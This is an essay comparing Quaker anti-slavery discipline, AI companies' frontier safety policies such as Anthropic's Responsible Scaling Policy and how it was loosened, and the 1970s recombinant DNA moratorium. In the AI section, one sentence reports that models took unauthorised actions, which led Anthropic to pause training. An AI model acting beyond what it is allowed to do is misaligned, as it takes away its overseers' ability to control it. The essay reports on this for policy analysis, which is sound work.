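The church lost few members over this rule. Philadelphia Monthly Meeting disowned seven slaveholders in 1778 and one in 1779. The Middletown meeting disowned three of the four members who refused to comply, and the Falls meeting disowned at most one. These figures come from the church's own account, which does not cover every meeting and leaves out anyone who had already drifted away. Still, most owners complied, probably because Friends had been visiting them for eighteen years before anyone threatened to expel them. According to Friends Journal,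 the last slaveholder was gone within twenty years of 1758, but the Yearly Meeting's minutes still mentioned some in 1781.

Owners who freed slaves gave up valuable property and also had to post a bond for each person freed, £30 in Pennsylvania and £200 in New Jersey. Some meetings then asked what former owners owed for past work. In 1778 New Garden Monthly Meeting took up the case of a man named Caesar, whose master had kept him as a slave for about ten years after he turned 21. A committee deducted one year to cover the cost of nursing him through smallpox and valued the other nine at £5 each. The heirs agreed to pay him the £45, as well as £42 that he had been required to set aside after gaining his freedom.

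Members adopted the rule, it cost them a good deal, and it held through the Revolutionary War. Most of the people whom Quakers freed in the 1770s would otherwise have remained slaves for life, because Pennsylvania's 1780 abolition law freed only children born after it passed, and only once they had worked until the age of 28.

The same system did not correct every wrong that troubled its members. In 1763 Woolman visited a Native American town on the Susquehanna River and came to believe that colonists, including Quakers, had unjustly pushed the Lenape and their neighbours off their land. He wrote this in his journal but apparently took it no further, and no visiting committee ever asked Friends to give land back. Giving up slaves was expensive for a minority of Quakers, but giving back land would have affected almost every Quaker farmer, because almost all of them lived on former Lenape land.

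### The campaign in Britain

Quakers began to campaign publicly before they had finished reforming their own members. Benezet wrote tracts that drew on slave traders' own accounts. Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* describes letters he sent to influential people in Britain, including the lawyer Granville Sharp, the Methodist leader John Wesley and Queen Charlotte. In 1783, 273 British Quakers signed a petition to Parliament against the slave trade, and ministers praised their humanity but took no action.

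Quakers were badly placed to do this alone. They refused to swear oaths, which kept them out of Parliament, and many of their neighbours thought them peculiar. When twelve men formed a committee in London in May 1787 to abolish the slave trade, nine were Quakers, but the campaign's public representatives were Anglicans. Sharp chaired the committee. Thomas Clarkson, who had read Benezet while writing a prize essay at Cambridge, toured the slaving ports to interview sailors and collect records. William Wilberforce argued for abolition of the trade in the House of Commons. The Quakers contributed money, a printer and a network of correspondents in towns across the country. The committee decided to oppose only the slave trade and leave slavery for later, because it thought Parliament was more likely to agree to that.

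Parliament received about a hundred petitions in 1788, including one from Manchester with more than 10,000 names. The Commons still rejected Wilberforce's motion in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners then called for a boycott of sugar grown by slaves, which Woolman had himself given up about thirty years earlier. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not pass the measure.

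War with revolutionary France began the next year, and popular campaigning came to look like sedition. Clarkson gave up in exhaustion in 1794, and the committee almost stopped meeting. Abolitionists regrouped in 1804, and in 1806 won a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a war measure. The act abolishing the whole British trade passed in 1807, after the Commons voted for it 283 to 16. The Quakers kept their rule for themselves throughout, but public support for the campaign collapsed under the first serious pressure and took a decade to recover.

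### Why Britain abolished the trade

Historians disagree about how much any of these campaigners mattered. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence, and that Britain gave up the slave trade when its new industrial economy no longer needed it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies' share of British trade was higher around 1800 than before the American war, so Parliament abolished a profitable business. Drescher's trade figures remain strong evidence against the general claim of decline. A narrower economic argument survives, which is that a glut of sugar just before 1807 gave established planters less reason to fight for new slaves.

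Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) better explains the timing. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without acting against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this by turning slavery into a test of character. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war, the British had a reason to prove their virtue. In his account, other people suddenly had a reason to listen to arguments the Quakers had been making, largely unchanged, for years.

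Enslaved people also pushed Britain toward abolition. Revolts and escapes made slavery costly and dangerous to maintain, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his life story in 1789, campaigned in Britain. The revolution that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 frightened many members of Parliament away from reform at first. But it also ruined Britain's largest competitor in sugar, which lowered the economic cost of abolition, and it showed that islands that kept importing captives could face a revolution too. Later revolts, especially the one in Jamaica in 1831, had a clearer influence on the decision to end slavery itself.

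The Quakers' discipline explains why they were ready first. In 1787 they were the only sizeable group in Britain with a rule against the slave trade, long practice in running committees and little risk of being called hypocrites. Their discipline cannot explain why hundreds of thousands of non-Quakers signed petitions against the trade five years later, or why a majority in Parliament voted to abolish it in 1807.

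Denmark offers a rough comparison. It had hardly any Quakers and no mass campaign, yet in 1792 its government decreed an end to the Danish slave trade from 1803. This suggests that a state could act without pressure from a committed minority. But the Danish trade was small, and the officials who planned the decree expected Britain to abolish its own trade soon, largely because of the campaign Quakers had helped to start.

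## AI companies' written safety policies: adoption, copying and loosening

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a company sets out which abilities in an AI model would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these documents in writing rules for the industry. Anthropic's central promise was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and in November it announced that it had met one of its most serious thresholds.

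### Going first and hoping rivals follow

The Quakers bound their own members before they asked anything of outsiders, and Anthropic's founders had a similar plan. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this plan a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One company shows that a careful practice is workable, and its rivals adopt it because they compete for the same staff and customers. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

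The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its appeal. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to build leading models to have this influence, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei acknowledges this tension. The Quakers did not face it, because they could set an example by freeing slaves without first acquiring more.

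An earlier attempt to lead by example had mixed results. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions while watching for misuse, and published the full model that November. Few developers copied this staged release. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica in August, and Salesforce released a slightly larger model all at once in September. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it. Most leading American companies now do the same with their best models, but they would probably have done so anyway, because selling access is also how they make money.

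### Threshold, test, safeguard, promise

A frontier safety policy has four parts. The company names a dangerous ability (the threshold), tests its models for it, lists the safeguards a model with that ability would need, and commits to a response if those safeguards are missing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. To test for this, Anthropic has compared how well people plan such a project with and without a model. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

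A model over the threshold could do harm in two ways, and each needs its own safeguard. First, a user might talk the model into helping with something dangerous, so Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It also pays outsiders who find ways around them. Second, a thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it without classifiers, so the weights need to be protected by computer security.

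The promise covers what a developer does when a safeguard isn't ready. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general idea, uses this same example. If a developer cannot stop users from getting help with a weapon, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models that can give such help until its security is good enough.

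In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it switched on the safeguards without waiting for proof. So it did adopt the practice, even though classifiers take work to build, use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. Anthropic counts the pressure its policy put on staff to complete such work as one of the policy's successes. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible, because a safeguard that annoys customers is easy to postpone without a deadline.

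### From a non-profit's draft to law

The phrase "responsible scaling policy" came from ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and changed its name to METR in December 2023. Members of the AI safety community wrote ARC Evals' text on these policies. The text credits Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, with much of the content. It also thanks Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for help with framing and language.

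Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted the general version. But ARC Evals had already been consulting with several parties on such policies, and one term in Anthropic's policy shows its influence. ARC Evals studied the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for this ability and used the same name.

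ARC Evals hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both used different vocabulary for much the same structure. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The first version of its framework barred the company from releasing a model that still scored above medium after safeguards, and from further developing one that still scored critical.

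Days after Google DeepMind's policy came out, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define which risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count twelve companies with such a policy by early 2026. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had none a year after the deadline.

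Governments helped written safety policies spread, and some companies might have written theirs just to satisfy them. But governments had learned partly from the same community what to ask for. ARC Evals noted in September 2023 that Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had discussed responsible scaling in a speech, and that a California state senator had discussed it in a press release. The senator was probably Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

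SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and those that do undertake to define levels of risk and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for SB 53, the EU code and New York's RAISE Act.

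ARC Evals wanted voluntary policies to serve as practice for regulation, and that part of its plan worked within about two years. It also expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers set for themselves, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to follow their own standards.

### How the promise to stop disappeared

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Several revisions added something. In 2024 it created a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews. Many others loosened a requirement, as the changelog and Williams and Freund's comparison of the versions show:

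| Date | What Anthropic loosened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crossing the threshold for autonomous replication now led to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards. Full evaluations moved from every three months to every six. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
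| February 2026 | The promise to stop went, and protection against theft by states became a recommendation to the whole industry. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic had to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, where before it had to show them to all regularly cleared staff. |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, rushed evaluations every three months may well be worse than thorough ones every six. The May 2025 change looks more questionable, because eight days later the company announced that it was meeting the standard it had just narrowed. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, and that a dishonest employee would add little to that danger.

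Anthropic's promise to pause training always had an exception. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. According to Williams and Freund, the same version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version made the exception much broader, applying it whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

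Escape clauses spread from company to company much as the policies had. ARC Evals had recommended one in 2023, provided that any developer using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others did the same. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

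Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception the general rule. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do, and Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably dangerous model. It also promises to delay if all the competitors close to building such a model can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

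Anthropic's first policy gave it a threshold near zero, in Granovetter's terms, because it would stop regardless of what other companies did. Now, unless it is well ahead, it waits for strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful before it stops. If all the companies adopt that rule, each can wait for the others and none ever has to stop.

Karnofsky, who had helped frame the original idea and had since joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. The company's main argument is that if careful developers stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones will take the lead. A second argument, which Williams and Freund also report, is that the old policy gave everyone involved a reason to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a ruinous pause.

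There is some evidence for that second argument. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for about a year, so the timing may be a coincidence. Either way, Anthropic was judging its own models under a rule that could have made it fall behind its competitors, and each judgement was a closer call than the last.

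Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they valued the new public list of safety goals and the new regular report on the risks of all the company's important models, including some unreleased ones. They still worried that other companies would copy the loosening without the reports.

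The honesty argument is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but accepting it means admitting that the promise did not survive pressure. ARC Evals had described the problem of careless rivals in 2023 and written a clause to deal with it. By 2026 the problem was the same and the models were much closer to the thresholds, so the company withdrew the promise as it was starting to matter.

### Meeting the research threshold

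Anthropic treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in its own right, because every other dangerous ability could then arrive before anyone was ready. A model meets the threshold for this danger if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

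Doubling the rate is harder than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. A year at double the rate would have to match two normal years, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it disclosed its progress towards the threshold in its filings for investors. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared successive drafts of these filings. Early in November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, Anthropic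 had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The outside evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for complete logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for misbehaviour by staff or models. It also calls for ambitious security research, tests of the models' character and an outside review of the company's risk report. Anthropic does seem to meet related goals when they are modest. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October the company had already built an automated system for finding holes in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early.

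Anthropic's 2025 policy had a closely related threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it tied the higher thresholds to security that the company did not expect to achieve soon. If that policy had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to stop, invoke its escape clause, or argue that an expectation about future models did not count.

Anthropic did slow down, though no rule required it to. In the summer of 2026 it paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, his main reasons were to protect the weights better and improve alignment, so the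 threshold may have played no part in the decision. Still, the old policy would have required protecting the weights first.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models until its classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Reuters compared this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

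Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage if it lasts and rivals do not slow down too. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company had argued that a pause by a single developer would only change who leads. Its behaviour since then suggests that it can tolerate short delays and prefers to choose them itself.

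### Scores for keeping promises

Anthropic's record may not be typical, since it has made more promises than most companies. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues assessed sixteen companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. They used a detailed scoring sheet based on the commitments and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

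These scores probably understate how much the companies do, particularly on security, because a careful company has reasons to keep its security methods private. But companies are under little pressure to keep promises that nobody outside can check.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve published frontier safety policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could therefore follow its own policy fully and still fall far short of normal practice in those industries.

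After its policy's first year, Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced a set of test tasks without formally updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. None of these lapses was serious, and few rivals have published anything as frank. In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic responded partly by changing or clarifying the rule.

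### Who can punish a company that rewrites its own rule

Anthropic can change its own safety policy, whereas a slaveholder facing disownment by a Quaker meeting could not change the meeting's rule himself. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year that the company has followed its procedures. These checks may catch the company breaking its policy, but if it first changes the policy to permit something, there is no violation to catch.

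California's SB 53 also lets large developers loosen their own safety policies. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its published framework. But the developer may change that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so it can revise its more ambitious voluntary policy without changing the one the state enforces.

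European officials have stronger powers. Under the AI Act, they can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. Such an order is the closest thing in the industry to disownment, although it comes from a government rather than from colleagues. A company that has signed the code of practice has committed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and it cannot drop that commitment by editing a document on its own website. However, the company makes the first judgement of which risks are acceptable.

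Colleagues and the public can criticise a company for breaking its safety commitments, but they can't force it to comply. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the model stayed on sale.

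Criticism can still enforce a norm if enough of the right people join in. A leading company with no safety policy would now face a lot of criticism, as well as legal trouble in California. But criticism never became strong enough to enforce a norm of stopping when safeguards are not ready. Members of the AI safety community were best placed to shame Anthropic in February 2026, but they disagreed about whether it had done anything wrong. Some of them worked there, including one who had led the rewrite of its safety policy.

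## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary halt replaced by rules tied to grants

In July 1974, eleven American biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop doing two kinds of genetic experiment. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Seven months later, participants at a conference agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned those precautions into rules for its grant holders. The biologists only briefly gave up experiments they could have done immediately, and the NIH took over enforcement before there was much money to be made.

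### Gene splicing and its feared dangers

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A biologist cuts open a plasmid with an enzyme, then cuts DNA from another organism, such as a frog, with the same enzyme. The cut ends stick together, so a piece of frog DNA can close the loop. The biologist then puts the loop into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA every time it divides. The added DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so the result is not half frog and half bacterium (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

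Most biologists used the bacterium *E. coli*, which was easy to grow and which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* calls perhaps the best-understood species in the world. But other strains live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. A laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumour virus might escape and pass the gene on, though nobody knew how likely that was.

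In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed his own experiment before he asked other people to wait.

### The letter and the conference

In June 1973, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids heard that splicing DNA had become easy. They voted by a large majority to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and then voted 48 to 42 to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

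In the short letter that came out of this meeting, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself. For experiments that spliced ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that their requests would mean delaying or abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

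About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with journalists watching. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without replacing it with rules. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill. Many participants later remembered this warning as a turning point. The next day nearly everyone voted to resume most experiments under safeguards.

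The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, a principle that still shapes laboratory safety. The participants thought containment should be strict at first and change as people learned more. They also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended.

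### How the NIH graded an experiment

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned the most dangerous experiments, including the deliberate release of any altered organism, and graded the rest in two ways.

Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was much like a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for work that sprayed droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward so that germs would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, staff worked in a sealed facility, using gloves fixed into airtight cabinets, and showered before leaving.

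Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, and relied on bacteria that would die if they escaped. EK1 used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut, with a suitable plasmid or virus to carry the new DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria, the carrier or both so that the new DNA had at most about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

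Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the combinations. These are some of the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist splices in a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 with safer bacteria | EK2, or EK3 in a P3 laboratory |
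| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and reptiles | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

A biologist looking for the hen's gene for egg white would start with a mixture of all the hen's DNA, which might include a hidden virus, so she would need a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. If she first purified the fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, she could drop one level in either the laboratory or the bacteria. Once she had isolated bacteria containing only the gene she wanted and shown that it was harmless, she could move to P2 and EK1.

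To get an NIH grant for recombinant DNA work, a researcher had to describe the possible hazards and her precautions in the application. Her university had to certify that it had the right facilities, and the scientists who judged the proposal also reviewed its safety. The NIH needed few inspectors because applicants had to show that they were prepared before they received any money.

The rules could make experiments difficult to carry out. By January 1977 the NIH had approved only a few EK2 systems and nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so anyone who wanted to do a shotgun experiment with human DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. In September 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to such a laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, to look for the human insulin gene. After several weeks, they discovered that rat DNA had contaminated their samples.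 By then Genentech, a young company, had become the first to make human insulin in bacteria. It used genes that chemists had built from scratch, which the rules treated more leniently.

### Why scientists obeyed

The halt was universally observed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, even though many scientists protested against it. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, so this means only that nobody caught a violator. That is still some evidence of compliance, because biologists had a strong motive to expose a rival who cheated.

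In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could splice genes, and most of their leaders knew each other. The signers included Berg, as well as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the standard method. When other scientists asked Cohen for his plasmid, he first made them promise in writing not to use it for the riskiest experiments. A halt is much easier to keep when the people asking for it would otherwise be doing the work. Most signers of the 2023 letter asking for an AI pause were not in that position.

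The signers also asked for very little. Biologists could continue most research, including much gene splicing, and could expect a decision at a meeting within a few months. Waiting delayed some of their work without ending their careers, and they had good reason to think that their competitors were waiting too. If the signers had asked everyone to give up gene splicing indefinitely, younger scientists with no other project would have had much more reason to refuse.

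Public funding mattered most after the halt ended. Nearly all the American scientists involved worked at universities and depended on federal grants, and other agencies soon adopted the NIH's rules. A researcher who ignored the rules risked losing the money for all her other work as well.

Berg and his colleagues have a good claim to have brought government rules on gene splicing forward by several years, during which the number of laboratories doing this work grew quickly. Governments would probably have written rules eventually without the letter, since gene splicing was bound to attract attention. But officials in the United States and Britain were relying on scientists to tell them that there was a problem. The NIH created its committee because Berg and his colleagues asked for one, and a British government working party formed in response to the letter had reported by January 1975.

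### What happened to people who broke the rules

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, became the best-known offender. In 1980 he treated two patients with a severe inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed it to DNA containing a working copy of the gene they needed, and returned it. His university's committee on human experiments had not approved the treatment, and he had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. The patients got neither better nor worse. Cline had to resign as head of his division, and he lost some of his federal grants.

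Cline had broken the rules on human experiments as well as those on DNA, so his punishment is weak evidence of how the NIH would have treated a purely technical breach. An earlier case at the University of California, San Francisco, is more informative. In 1977, biologists there cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. When *Science* reported the story, they had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee, but they kept their funding. They never argued that the rule did not apply to them, which suggests that biologists had come to see it as binding even when breaking it endangered nobody.

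### Cambridge asks its own citizens

Scientists had designed these rules with little help from the people who lived near their laboratories. In the summer of 1976, Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Several Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, spoke against the plan. The city council asked Harvard and MIT to halt all P3 and P4 work for six months while a board of citizens studied the question.

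The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. According to Talbot, none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA when the city appointed them. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, with a few additions. The council adopted the recommendations as city law the following month. Several other towns passed similar laws, as did New York State and Maryland.

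Both sides could claim some support from this. The citizens ended up close to where the scientists had started, so the NIH's rules were probably not just self-serving. But the citizens showed that people without training could learn enough to judge the matter, which undermines the excuse that it was too technical for outsiders. Their laws also covered local laboratories without federal grants, which the NIH could not regulate.

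Congress tried to do the same for the whole country and failed. Members introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Private companies could therefore ignore the NIH's rules wherever state or local law did not apply. Many followed them anyway, partly because they risked lawsuits and feared that an accident would bring the bills back. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH.

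### Loosening the rules

In June 1977, experts on infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn E. coli K-12 into a dangerous germ. The NIH published proposed changes, mailed them to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revised rules of December 1978 lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also gave outsiders a larger role by requiring that at least six of the advisory committee's 25 members know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and that each university's safety committee include two members from outside the university.

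From then on, the NIH revised the rules about every three months, usually to loosen them. It also paid for experiments on the risks. In one, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By 1983, laboratories had made millions of bacterial strains containing recombinant DNA, and Talbot reported that no actual hazard had appeared.

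The biologists had said from the beginning that the rules should start strict and relax if the evidence allowed, and Singer records that the 1976 guidelines required substantial new information before any change. The NIH relaxed its rules as the danger came to look smaller. Anthropic also loosened its safety policy, but it removed its promise to stop while its models were becoming more dangerous.

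There was also pressure to loosen the rules. American scientists feared falling behind Europeans, companies wanted to sell insulin, and Congress was threatening to pass a stricter law. Because the evidence favoured looser rules too, nobody found out whether biologists would have kept strict rules if the evidence had still supported them but their competitors had ignored them.

### The case against Asilomar

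Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who had sat on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that a small group of scientists had limited the debate to how to stop altered bacteria from escaping. They left out who should control the technology, what people ought to use it for, and whether some of the work should happen at all. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

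The more serious omission was weapons. The Soviet Union was then setting up a large secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. A rule about accidental escapes, enforced through American grants, could not have prevented this. An open discussion in California might not have stopped it either, but governments would at least have learned that leading biologists considered deliberate misuse a real possibility.

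In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that scientists kept control of safety by treating it as a technical problem, then used the Falmouth findings to persuade Congress that no law was needed. Some of them also had money at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and Stanford applied for a patent on his and Cohen's method in November 1974, while the halt was still in force. Talbot instead attributes the bills' failure to disagreement among their supporters about what should be in them. Both explanations are probably true, because a divided Congress is easier to lobby.

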